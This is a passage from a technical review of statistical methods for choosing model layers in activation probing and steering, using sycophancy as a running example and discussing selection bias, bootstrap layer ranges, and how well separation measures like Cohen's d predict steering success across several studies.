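The errors aren't independent. Every layer's d comes from the same replies, and the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next. An unusually blatant sycophantic reply can therefore raise d at many layers at once. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, each error has a part common to all layers and a part specific to one layer. Only the second part inflates the maximum:

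expected peak ≈ 2 + 2.07 × 0.245 × √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation ρ between layers | Expected peak (true d = 2) | Standard deviation of the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 2.05 | 0.24 |

Correlation reduces the upward bias but doesn't make the profile more accurate. At ρ = 0.9, the whole curve could easily lie 0.23 too high or too low, and its smoothness is easy to mistake for precision.

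In real models, the correlation is probably highest between neighbouring layers and fades with distance, so a 32-layer profile might behave like a handful of independent values. With five such values, the expected peak would be about 2.3.

The bias grows with the number of locations researchers search. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B for ones where the arrangement of demographic groups matches their real opinions. Most of the locations were attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. At each location, Robbani calculated the rank correlation between the distances separating the groups' activations and the differences between the groups' survey answers.

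To measure the bias, Robbani chose the best head on part of the data and scored it on the rest. One version held out one of four prompt templates, and the other held out half of the groups.

| Groups defined by | Highest correlation among 1,024 heads | Held-out correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
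| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The drop is proportionally largest where the correlation is weakest. A little of it may come from using less data to choose the head, which makes a poor choice more likely. The choice was also unstable. For religion and party, the same head was chosen in 87 of 200 random splits of the groups, and for race and religion, Robbani calls the choice a lottery.

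### Peaks on a plateau

When several layers separate the groups equally well, sampling error determines which has the highest measured value. If ten layers had the same true d and independent errors, each would have a 10% chance of being the peak.

Telling a plateau from a real peak requires the standard error of the difference between two layers, which is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the standard error of one layer, where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' estimates. With a standard error of 0.245 and ρ = 0.9, it is 0.11. A gap of 0.1 between two layers is well within error, but a gap of 0.3 is not. Comparing separate confidence intervals would not reveal that the 0.3 gap exceeds the error, because each interval extends about 0.48 either side of its value and the two would overlap heavily.

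*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a peak that is hard to distinguish from a plateau. Lee trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 4B to separate coherent statements from contradictory, paradoxical or otherwise problematic ones. The 85 statements came from 17 families, each with a problematic statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. In one family, the problematic statement describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the control describes a square drawn inside a circle. Lee kept each family together in cross-validation, so no probe was tested on a rewording of a statement it was trained on.

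Balanced accuracy was 0.50 at the embedding, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18. It then stayed above 0.70 and ended at 0.76. The test has only 17 coherent statements, so misclassifying one lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.03, which is also the gap between layer 18 and the last layer. Accuracy rises through the first half of the model, but the test is too small to establish that layer 18 is better than the layers after it.

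There is better evidence that the separation itself isn't due to chance. Lee shuffled the labels within each family 1,999 times at layer 18, and no shuffle matched the real accuracy, so p = 0.0005. Multiplying by 35, for the embedding and the 34 layers, corrects for choosing the best depth and gives 0.0175, the smallest value this design could produce. This doesn't correct the accuracy of 0.79, which is still the highest of 35 estimates. The separation could also reflect a difference in how Lee wrote the controls, because every coherent statement is a control.

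Choosing by variance share would again give a different layer for the same activations. Lee ran PCA at four depths, and the top two components explained the most variance at layer 12 (94%, compared with 74% at layer 18). The top component alone explained 92% at layer 12 and correlated almost perfectly with the length of the activation vector. Its share fell to 26% after Lee rescaled the vectors to length 1.

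### Early peaks from words and format

Early layers already carry information about individual words, so two groups that differ in wording can separate there. Henry found peaks at the first or second layer in tens of concept-model combinations, mainly for concepts with strong word cues, such as credibility.

The cause of shallow peaks is uncertain. The obvious explanation is that they come from particular words, in which case their directions should resemble the embeddings of words such as "reliable" or "dubious" more than the directions at deep peaks do. Henry's direct test didn't support this, since the cosines were about 0.02 at both shallow and deep peaks. But the test was small, and the first layers may transform a word's embedding enough to hide the resemblance.

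A more practical check is to measure how well the groups separate without the model in question. Lee's classifiers based on word and character frequencies scored 0.49 and 0.52, so simple word cues are unlikely to explain the probe's 0.79. For the derailed responses, *From Behavior to Mechanism* describes a control probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses. The control probe still reached 0.72 on the same prompts, apparently because ambiguous prompts are more likely to cause derailment. The large model's 0.74 at layer 20 is only slightly higher, so only the rise in later layers is evidence of something beyond what a small model can extract from the prompt.

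The sycophancy researchers could also compute the profile on test replies with new wording. An early peak that depends on particular phrases should shrink, while a later peak that reflects agreement with the user should remain. This is safer than excluding the first 30% of layers, as Kumar did for deception, because exclusion would also hide any real early representation of sycophancy.

### Directions that change between layers

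Two layers with the same d may have very different concept directions. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of the main region around a peak, for 17 concepts in 29 base models. The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. If the direction had stayed the same, estimation noise alone would have lowered the cosine only to about 0.97. The largest change between adjacent layers corresponded to a mean cosine of 0.62, or about 52 degrees.

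The difference of means can change direction across layers even if the model's representation of the concept doesn't rotate, because it contains everything that distinguishes the two groups. Suppose sycophantic and candid replies differ at layer 8 by 3 along a word-related direction and by 1 along a perpendicular agreement direction, and at layer 20 by 1 and 3 respectively. The difference of means turns by 53 degrees, although neither underlying direction has moved.

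A direction from the peak layer may not work at other layers. Henry proposed taking the direction from the last layer of the region that contains the peak, after the direction has settled, and applying it at the next layer. Removing the direction this way reduced separation more than using the peak layer did in 341 of 493 cases. But it did better than control layers at matched depth in only 263 cases (53%), which is no better than chance. The advantage therefore seems to come from using deeper layers, whether or not the direction has settled.

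The evidence for settling is also mixed. For regions that ended before the last layer, the mean cosine between the region's final direction and the direction at the next layer was 0.83, which is still a turn of about 34 degrees.

Researchers can test whether one sycophancy direction works across a whole plateau by taking the direction from each layer and measuring held-out d along it at all the other layers. If d stays high, one direction is enough. If d drops after two or three layers, each layer needs its own direction, even though the profile is flat.

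### The effect of token position

A profile describes one token position, and another position may give a different height or peak. Attention has to copy information from the token where it arises to the token where the researchers record it. If a reply endorses the user's mistake halfway through, the endorsement might be detectable there at layer 10 but reach the last token only at layer 18. The later peak at the last token would then reflect when the information arrived there.

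The most accurate token position also depends on the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a last-token probe does best with 100 labels, but with 10,000 labels its error is 0.025 to 0.046 higher than that of a probe that learns how to weight the last several tokens. Researchers with a few hundred replies therefore have some reason to keep the last token, but they should repeat the depth profile at another position before naming a peak layer.

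Henry used only the last token in the Concept Allocation Zone study and lists this as a limitation. This limitation matters most for concepts that appear at different token positions, as harmfulness and refusal do.

Gao and colleagues added a new, untrained token to the end of every prompt and padded the instructions to equal length, so both versions of a question have the same token at the same position. Any separation at that token must come from the earlier text.

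### Reporting a range of layers

The sycophancy researchers could handle the choice of layer as follows:

1. Set aside half of the 100 questions before looking at any profile.
2. On the other half, compute the cross-validated profile, then bootstrap it by drawing questions at random with replacement. Keep the two replies to a question together and use the same draw at every layer.
3. Record the peak layer in each of 1,000 draws, and the difference in d between each layer and the original peak.
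4. Report every layer whose difference from the peak is within its bootstrap error, along with how often each layer came top.
5. Choose a layer or a window from this range, fit the direction on the first half of the questions and report d on the half set aside.

In step 2, the researchers should split the questions into cross-validation folds first and then draw separately within each fold. If they draw before splitting, copies of the same reply can end up in both training and test folds.

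A bootstrap can also show that the data are too sparse to support a decision. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) bootstraps separation scores for three concepts in 14 models, each computed from just 16 pairs of prompts. The median 95% interval is 3.36 units wide, while the thresholds for "pass" and "critical" are 1.5 units apart. In 26 of the 42 cases, the interval includes the pass threshold.

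The paper recommends reporting the lower end of the interval because the direction was chosen to maximise separation on those pairs. This is sensible but may not be enough. The bootstrap reuses stored projections, so any overfitting in the direction probably affects every draw.

Before interpreting the peak's location, researchers should check that the peak is higher than chance would produce anywhere in the model. To do this, they shuffle the labels, compute the profile with the same shuffled labels at every layer, and record its highest value. Repeating this gives a null distribution for the maximum.

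With 50 held-out examples per group, a layer chosen in advance must have a d above 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. For the highest of 32 independent layers, the threshold would be 0.59. Real layers are correlated, so their threshold is between these two values, and shuffling finds it because it preserves the correlation. Lee's multiplication by 35 ignores the correlation, so it is stricter than necessary.

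This test checks whether there is any separation, but it measures little about its size or location. In Robbani's data on race and religion, the best head's correlation of 0.45 passed the test (p = 0.0155), but the held-out correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32.

Gao and colleagues report a window of layers instead of a single peak. They calculated paired d for short runs of neighbouring coordinates in the activation and averaged the highest values at each layer. They kept every layer that scored at least 80% of the maximum, which gave layers 11 to 20 of 28 for Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of 40 for GLM-4-9B. They used 50 questions from the training data for this step and tested their interventions on separate questions.

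Their bootstrap supports the window much better than it supports any single layer. They drew 500 samples from 1,000 questions for the Qwen model and scored the layers in two ways. With projections onto a random direction, layer 19 scored highest. With projections onto the difference of means, layer 12 scored highest, and the top ten were layers 11 to 20. In the second ranking, the mean scores fell only from 0.730 to 0.635 between first and tenth place, while the 95% intervals were 0.15 to 0.21 wide.

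Separation was also much lower under shuffled labels. But Gao and colleagues kept the projection settings fixed during the shuffles, so the shuffled scores give a valid chance level only for the random direction.

The 80% rule has no statistical basis. Gao and colleagues chose it because the layers above that level matched the clearest separation in their PCA plots. With very large samples, a layer at 81% of the maximum could be clearly worse than the best one, while with 20 questions a layer at 75% might be just as good. A range based on bootstrap differences adjusts to the amount of data. The fixed rule is, however, easy to apply in the same way to several models.

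## Does the best-separated layer control the behaviour?

Suppose the sycophancy researchers find that held-out d peaks at layer 18 and is nearly as high from layer 14 to layer 22. To make the model less sycophantic, they might intervene at layer 18 because separation is highest there. Some studies support choosing a layer this way, but at least one found no connection between separation and steering.

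### Reading, use and steering

"The model represents sycophancy at layer 18" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The concept is readable at this layer | Measure held-out d along a concept direction |
| The model uses the concept at this layer | Remove the direction, or swap in its value from another text, and see whether the behaviour changes |
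| Steering works at this layer | Add a multiple of the direction and see whether the behaviour changes |

Cohen's d tests only the first claim. To see why, let y be the model's logit for the sycophantic answer minus its logit for the candid one, where a logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. If g is the gradient of y with respect to the activation at layer 18, a small push of length α along a unit vector u changes y by about

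α gᵀu.

The gradient g depends on what the later layers do with the activation. It doesn't appear in the formula for d, which depends only on how the activations are arranged at layer 18. A direction can separate the groups perfectly and still have no effect on the answer if no later layer responds to it.

Steering can also work along a direction that separates the groups poorly. In the earlier two-coordinate example, sycophantic replies score 2 higher on length and 1 higher on agreement, but d along the difference of means is only 0.62 because length is noisy. If later layers respond only to agreement, adding the mean difference still raises agreement by 1, the full gap between the groups. It also raises the length coordinate by 2, which might have side effects.

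Successful steering at a layer doesn't show that the model uses the concept there. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so a vector added at layer 12 might first affect the computation at layer 20. A concept can also be readable at a layer where steering has little effect. For example, sycophancy might still be readable at layer 30, after the last layer that responds to it, and adding a vector there would do little.

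A removal test can miss a direction that the model uses, because the model may carry the same information along other directions and rely on those once the first is removed.

### Behaviours that separate well tend to steer well

Braun and colleagues compared separation with steering on their 36 multiple-choice datasets, always at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. They computed the difference of means from 250 training questions per dataset and added it while the model answered 500 other questions. For each question, they recorded how much the logit of the answer showing the behaviour rose relative to the other answer's logit.

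Datasets with a high d′, which equals |d| for groups of equal size, had larger average steering effects and fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way. In the longer thesis version, Braun reports significant rank correlations between d′ and both outcomes, and between d′ and the datasets' ranking by steerability. Steerability here is the slope of the average logit difference as the multiplier on the vector goes from −1.5 to 1.5. With 36 datasets, a rank correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, so a significant correlation can still be too weak for d′ to predict accurately.

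The link between separation and steerability is clearest along the steering direction. Along the Fisher discriminant, Braun's plots show similar separation across most of the steerability ranking, with overlap only among the least steerable datasets. A classifier can find a direction that separates two groups even when adding the difference of means doesn't reliably turn one kind of answer into the other. The discriminant's overfitting, mentioned earlier, probably also increases the separation.

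Agreement between pairs was another good predictor of steerability. When the pairs' differences point in very different directions, they mostly cancel in the average, so the mean difference is short. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25 between a pair's difference and the steering vector.

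#### A variance measure that predicts steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. For every dataset and layer, they built a steering vector from half of the questions and measured the same kind of slope on the other half.

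Their main measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖Δ‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀),

in the notation used for Henry's separation measure S. It equals S²/2, so it ranks layers exactly as S does. For groups of equal size, the share of the total variance that comes from the group difference is SNR/(SNR + 2). The study is therefore a test of a variance share as a predictor of steering, though of the share due to the labels and not the top principal component's share.

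The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability. The columns with controls combine all six models.

| Measure | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (based on how few random dimensions still separate the groups) | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
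| Intrinsic dimension of the paired differences | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

To investigate why the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations by adding some amount of a known concept direction to a random selection of other directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the difference of means and the true direction. Its correlation with the number of other active directions was only −0.33, and it was unrelated to how much the directions overlapped.

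The first of these results is what sampling error would produce. As in the earlier chance-level calculation, sampling error with n examples per group adds about 2 tr W / n to the squared length of the estimated difference. The cosine with the true difference is therefore about

√(SNR / (SNR + 1/n)).

With 100 examples per group, it is 0.71 if the true ratio is 0.01 and 0.95 if the true ratio is 0.1. A low ratio means that much of the steering vector is noise.

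Sampling error is probably not the whole explanation in real models. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, yet steering worked much better for some datasets than for others. For some behaviours, later layers may not respond to the direction of the average difference, even when it is well estimated. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their results are correlations and that a third factor could cause both good separation and good steering.

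### Using d′ to choose a layer

Hundia and colleagues tested whether d′ can replace a search over layers. For five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, they steered at each of the 22 layers from 10 to 31, with five strengths per layer, for a total of 110 runs per behaviour. They compared the best layer from this full search with the layer that had the highest d′, which takes 5 runs to test, and with the best of the three layers with the highest d′, which takes 15.

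The percentages below are the median share of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model. The d′ column shows the highest value across all behaviours, models and layers.

| Task and recorded activation | Highest d′ | Layer with highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 10.0 | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the reply | 6.9 | 89% | 100% |
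| Free text, last token before the reply | 29.3 | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the reply | 4.0 | 33% | 90% |

The layer with the highest d′ was sometimes a poor choice, which the medians don't show. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, steering raised Gemma's rate of behaviour-matching answers from 32% to 72% at the layer with the highest d′, but to 96% at the best layer. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the layer with the highest d′ lowered the rate from 86% to 82%. With 50 test questions, the standard error of each rate is around 5 percentage points, so the 4-point drop for sycophancy could be noise, but the 24-point gap between layers for hallucination is too large to be noise.

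A higher d′ doesn't make the choice of layer more reliable. The last token before the reply had by far the highest d′ but did worse than the average over the reply. Part of the separation at that token may come from the wording of the system prompts, which doesn't show where steering would change the reply.

The last token of the reply, which is the position used in the sycophancy researchers' own data, gave the worst results. For sycophancy in Qwen, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised a judge's score from 0.39 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best layer reached 0.84. With averaging over the reply instead, the layer with the highest d′ reached 0.83 and the best layer reached 0.89.

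Overfitting may contribute to the problem, because Hundia and colleagues computed d′ on the same 128 pairs they used to build the vector. By the earlier formula √(2r/n), the chance level for 128 examples per group is about 0.9 if the effective dimension is 50, and 2.5 if it is 400. In the last-token data, the highest d′ across layers ranged from 0.9 to 4.0, depending on the behaviour and model, so chance could account for much of the lower values. The layer with the highest d′ might then be the one whose variance spreads over the most directions. Held-out d would avoid this, but they didn't try it.

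For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy in Qwen, last-token d′ peaked between layers 24 and 30, while steering worked best between layers 14 and 18. By the end of the reply, activations in late layers may clearly reflect how the model behaved, but steering there leaves few later layers to process the change.

Even the good results lack a baseline, because Hundia and colleagues don't report how well a random layer or a fixed middle layer would have done. If 8 of the 22 layers steered almost as well as the best, three layers picked at random would include at least one of them 76% of the time. The top-three results therefore show that d′ produces a useful shortlist, but not how much better that shortlist is than a random one.

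Henry's removal experiments often worked better at layers deeper than the peak, which is also some reason to consider those layers. But the experiments measured separation, not behaviour, so they don't show where the model uses the concept.

### Predictions for individual outputs

A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual questions. In Braun and colleagues' data, steering moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even in the six most steerable datasets, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the format of the training prompts.

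Braun found that vectors from different prompt formats mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. Agreement was much weaker across individual questions, and some pairs of formats were negatively correlated. A dataset's d′ therefore can't indicate which questions will respond, because that partly depends on the format used to produce the vector.

Hundia and colleagues tried using the activation of each steered output to predict whether it showed the behaviour. After the model had answered under steering, they ran the finished text through it again without steering and projected the activation onto the line between the two training means. They predicted the behaviour if the projection fell on the behaviour's side of the midpoint. This method needs a finished output, so researchers couldn't use it to decide in advance whether to steer.

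The predictions were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for myopia (preferring a small immediate reward), corrigibility and hallucination, whose highest training d′ values were between 5 and 10. It was only −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, whose highest training d′ values were between 1.7 and 2.5.

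That is worse than the training separation implies. If the steered outputs had the same distributions as the training examples, and 80% of them showed the behaviour, a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5 would give a coefficient of about 0.5 to 0.7. Either overfitting inflated the training d′ values, or the steered outputs were distributed differently from the training examples.

The method mostly failed in free text. Most coefficients were near zero, and with about 30 outputs per test, a value between −0.36 and 0.36 could be due to chance. Many apparent successes came from cases where every steered reply showed the behaviour. The coefficient is undefined in those cases, so the researchers report accuracy instead, on which a rule that always predicts success would also score 100%.

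Vectors from the last token before the reply had very high d′ values in training, up to 29.3, but their predictions were no better. They separate activations recorded before the model has written anything, while the test activations come from the finished reply, and even perfect separation at one token position doesn't guarantee separation at another.

### No relation across 50 behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 targets, including personality traits, harmful behaviours, writing styles and famous people. They built each vector at layer 15 from 200 examples, using 20 questions for each of ten prompts (five for the behaviour and five against it). GPT-4.1 scored the steered replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the trait.

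Across 50 behaviours, the correlation between a vector's separation and the average trait score was −0.045 (95% interval about −0.32 to 0.24), and the rank correlation was −0.122. At least for this measure of separation, the interval rules out correlations of 0.7 or more, which Bhattarai and Alhanai found in most of their models.

Bas and Novak describe their measure of separation in one place as the mean difference between the activations of the two groups, and in another as the difference in trait scores between the two sets of training examples. Neither is Cohen's d, because neither is divided by the spread within the groups. Two behaviours that count as equally well separated here could therefore have very different values of d.

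Sampling error also adds to the length of the mean difference, as in the calculation above. Bas and Novak found that this vector got shorter and steering improved as they used more examples. The shortening is expected, since extra examples reduce the noise. A long vector from a small sample may be long mainly because it is noisy.

They measured the trait score itself rather than the improvement over an unsteered reply, so a model that already behaves in the desired way can score highly even if the vector does nothing. Scores also varied greatly with the type of target. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on average, slightly above the 87.9 that the same model reached with prompts. For famous people, steering scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompts. Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her life, and a single vector may not make the model recall them, however well it separates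 the training examples. When targets vary this much in what the model has to produce, any effect of separation is harder to detect.

### A predictor based on the output vocabulary

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tests whether the correct next token can already be read from an activation, instead of measuring the distance between groups. Billa uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix (the model's final token-scoring step) to activations from earlier layers. Accuracy is how often the correct token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of", has the highest score. Computing it requires no training or contrast set, only prompts with known one-token answers.

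To measure steering, Billa chose one answer in each family of prompts, such as one continent. The steering vector was the mean activation for prompts with that answer minus the mean for the other prompts. Adding this vector to the activations for the other prompts should make the chosen answer more likely.

Across 24 families with two possible answers each, each family's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering toward a continent raised its probability by up to 0.77. For odd versus even numbers, logit-lens accuracy never reached 5%, and steering usually changed the probability by less than 0.01.

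The correlation was strong only for closely matched tasks. When Billa compared families with different prompt formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. This makes the accuracy hard to use for ranking the varied behaviours that safety researchers study.

Across layers within a family, the rank correlations between accuracy and steering effect were between 0.63 and 0.92. Both rise with depth, which inflates these figures. After controlling for layer number in five families on Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation was 0.51, so accuracy contains information about steering effects beyond depth.

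In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the concept can be present without being steerable in this way. At layer 15 of 26, a small trained network could correct the activation so that the right token ranked first for more than 70% of prompts in all five families. Without the correction, logit-lens accuracy was zero and steering had no effect. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answers nonlinearly at this depth. The evidence is incomplete because the logit lens reads activations only through the unembedding matrix, and a linear probe with its own weights might also find the answer at layer 15.

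Logit-lens accuracy predicts the steering effect in large part because both depend on how well the activations line up with the output vocabulary. Near the end of the model, adding a vector to the activation roughly adds that vector's token scores to the output. If the vector's score for "France" is high, "France" becomes more likely.

This also limits which behaviours the method suits. Hundia and colleagues point out that sycophancy has no single correct token, since a model can agree with a user in many ways. For such behaviours, d′ has the advantage of needing only two groups of texts.

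### Why the results disagree

#### Comparing behaviours or comparing layers

Evidence that d′ identifies steerable behaviours doesn't show that it identifies the best layer for steering them. Suppose one behaviour has a d′ of about 6 and steers well at every layer, while another has a d′ of about 2 and steers badly at every layer. Here d′ perfectly predicts which behaviour steers better, but it doesn't help in choosing a layer for either one.

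Braun et al. and Bas and Novak each used a single layer, so their results cover differences between behaviours, not between layers. Bhattarai and Alhanai come closer to comparing layers because they control for dataset by removing each dataset's average. With this control, the Pearson correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74, although the rank correlation was lower, at 0.56. This suggests that the ratio is better at telling very good layers from very bad ones than at ordering the layers in between. The evidence about layers for d′ itself comes from Hundia et al.

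#### The length of the steering vector

Part of the correlation between separation and steerability may be built into the measures. In Braun's experiments, a multiplier of 1 adds the whole mean difference Δ, whatever its length. By the earlier approximation, the slope is

gᵀΔ = ‖Δ‖ × gᵀu,

and Cohen's d along the same direction is ‖Δ‖/s, where s is the within-group standard deviation. Both contain the length of Δ.

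Suppose two behaviours have the same spread, s = 1, and a push of length 1 raises y by 0.5 for both. If the gaps between their means are 2 and 4, then their d values are also 2 and 4, and their slopes are 1 and 2. Pushes of equal length would affect both behaviours equally, but the second looks more steerable because its steering vector is longer. This could matter in practice because steering vector lengths varied widely between Braun's datasets. Repeating the analysis with vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the correlation remains.

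With strong steering, a longer vector can reduce trait expression instead of increasing it. Bas and Novak multiplied their vectors by coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell as the text broke down. If they didn't rescale the vectors, the text would break down at a smaller coefficient for a longer vector. A larger separation could then raise the score at a coefficient of 1 and lower it at 10, and an average over both might show no relation between separation and the score.

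Hundia and colleagues reduce this problem by testing five strengths at each layer and using the best one. This makes their results less sensitive to vector length, though the best strength for an unusually long or short vector could still be missing from the five.

#### Answer tokens and free text

Multiple-choice studies usually measure a change in logits, which can detect a small effect even if the model's answer stays the same. Free text has to stay coherent over many tokens, and another model usually scores it. Bas and Novak's steered replies had an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompted replies, so incoherent text probably affected many of their trait scores.

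A judge may also give broken text a high score for the behaviour. In an example from Hundia and colleagues, strong steering toward corrigibility made Gemma repeat "What's gonna make it even better?" over and over. The judge scored the reply +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5, and 0 for fluency. The researchers therefore rejected any combination of layer and steering strength where more than 3 of 32 replies weren't fluent.

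Which layers work can depend on the type of answer. In Billa's five main families, logit-lens accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B peaks between layers 25 and 31 of 32, and steering tends to work best where accuracy is high. In the chat version of the same model, Hundia and colleagues found that the best layers for multiple-choice questions were between 11 and 18, except for sycophancy, where layer 20 was best.

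This difference probably comes from what the vectors represent. Billa's vector points toward a particular token, so adding it just before the output directly raises that token's score. Hundia and colleagues balance the answer letters, so their vector represents the behaviour but favours neither A nor B. The model must still compute which letter matches the behaviour in each question, which requires enough layers after the one where the vector is added.

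### Choosing where to steer sycophancy

For the sycophancy researchers, these results support building the vector from activations averaged over the reply, shortlisting layers by held-out d, and then steering at each shortlisted layer. Neighbouring layers often have nearly the same d and similar directions, so testing the three highest layers may reveal little more than testing one. Choosing layers from across the plateau, such as 14, 18 and 22, would test more of the model with the same number of steering runs.

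Researchers should also test a middle layer chosen in advance, to find out whether using d to choose the layer improves the results, and random vectors of the same length, to find out whether adding any vector of that length disrupts the replies. At each layer, they can try several vector lengths, set as fractions of the typical activation norm so that the results are comparable between layers. They should score fluency and factual accuracy separately from sycophancy, because a vector that makes the model disagree with everyone would lower sycophancy without making the replies more honest.

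If steering works better at layer 14 than at layer 18 despite a lower d, researchers should steer at layer 14. They would need a separate experiment to find where the model normally uses the concept. In a sycophantic run, before the model begins its reply, they could replace the projection at one layer at a time with its value from a candid run on the same question. If the reply becomes candid after the replacement at layer 18 but not at layer 26, the model probably uses that information somewhere between the two layers.

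## Comparing the measures across models

Suppose the sycophancy researchers repeat their measurements on a second model, which has 48 layers, and get a d of 1.8, compared with 2.4 for the first. Sycophancy may be harder to read in the second model, but the models also differ in tokeniser, chat format and effective dimension, and any of these could lower d even if both models represent sycophancy equally clearly.

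### Differences unrelated to the concept

Cohen's d cancels differences in the overall size of the activations between models, just as it does between layers. Rotating the activation space doesn't change d either, which matters because the coordinates of two separately trained models have no relation to each other.

But d can still change when models scale particular directions differently. In the earlier example of reply length and agreement, d is 0.62 along the difference of means. Suppose a second model holds the same information, but its agreement coordinate is four times as large, with a gap of 4 instead of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5. The difference of means then points more toward agreement, so d rises to 1.77.

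A classifier could sort the replies equally well in either model, because d along the Fisher discriminant is 2.06 in both. Replacing h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, doesn't change this d, because its square is ΔᵀW⁻¹Δ and (AΔ)ᵀ(AWAᵀ)⁻¹(AΔ) = ΔᵀW⁻¹Δ. However, a few hundred replies are too few to estimate d along the Fisher discriminant.

A model's width, the number of entries in its activations, affects d mainly through the effective dimension r. At the same true separation δ, a larger r raises in-sample d and lowers held-out d. Multiplying the two earlier approximations gives

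in-sample d × held-out d ≈ δ²,

so the square root of the product is a rough estimate of δ that doesn't depend on r. The estimate relies on the same assumption as those formulas, and it is unreliable when held-out d is near zero.

Tokenisers matter because a model needs several layers to join the pieces of a split word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this in Llama 2 7B by splitting words that its tokeniser would normally keep whole. They copied the activation at the last piece from one run into another, one layer at a time, and checked how far this moved the second run toward the first run's word. The copied activation had 80% of its full effect by layer 2 (counting from 0) for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Most of the increase in layers needed came between two and three pieces. If one model's tokeniser splits a word that signals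 the concept into three pieces and another's keeps it whole, early separation could appear several layers later in the first model.

The replies may differ too. If each model writes its own, a model that flatters lavishly produces replies that any model can easily distinguish from candid ones. Running both models on both sets of replies separates the effect of the text from the effect of the model processing it. Suppose that, with each model run on its own replies, d is 3.0 for the first model and 1.9 for the second. If the second model's d rises to 2.9 on the first model's replies, nearly all of the difference comes from the texts. Running both models on the same texts from a third source avoids the problem, although these may be replies that neither model would write.

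The same reply can be sycophantic from one model and an honest mistake from another. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, therefore keep a question in their controlled tests only if the model, asked neutrally, answers correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and gives the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other. Each model ends up with its own set of questions, so a comparison of d between models should use only the questions that pass for all of them.

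### Harmful and benign prompts in 21 models

SKIN-DEEP, by Lee and colleagues, shows how much the recording procedure can affect a comparison. It covers 21 chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but each analysis uses only some of them. It tests sixteen models on prompts without chat formatting and eight on prompts with it. It uses five models to check token position and four to compare how models arrange the prompts. The 500 harmful requests come from three safety test sets, and the 500 benign instructions, matched to them by token count, come from two collections of ordinary requests.

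The study finds its directions by contrastive PCA, which compares each chat model with its base version, the model before assistant training. If Σ_chat and Σ_base are the covariance matrices of the two versions on the same 1,000 prompts, the method takes the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀ(Σ_chat − 100 Σ_base)v.

The method doesn't use the labels. The factor of 100 nearly rules out directions with noticeable variance in the base model, so v is a direction whose variance comes mostly from the later training. This complicates comparisons between models, because if a base model already separates harmful from benign prompts along some direction, the method penalises that direction, and d may be low even for a chat model that separates the prompts very well.

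The table gives the results with chat formatting. Each peak is the highest value over all layers and over several components.

| Model | Peak d | Peak layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.03 | 22 of 32 | 0.69 |
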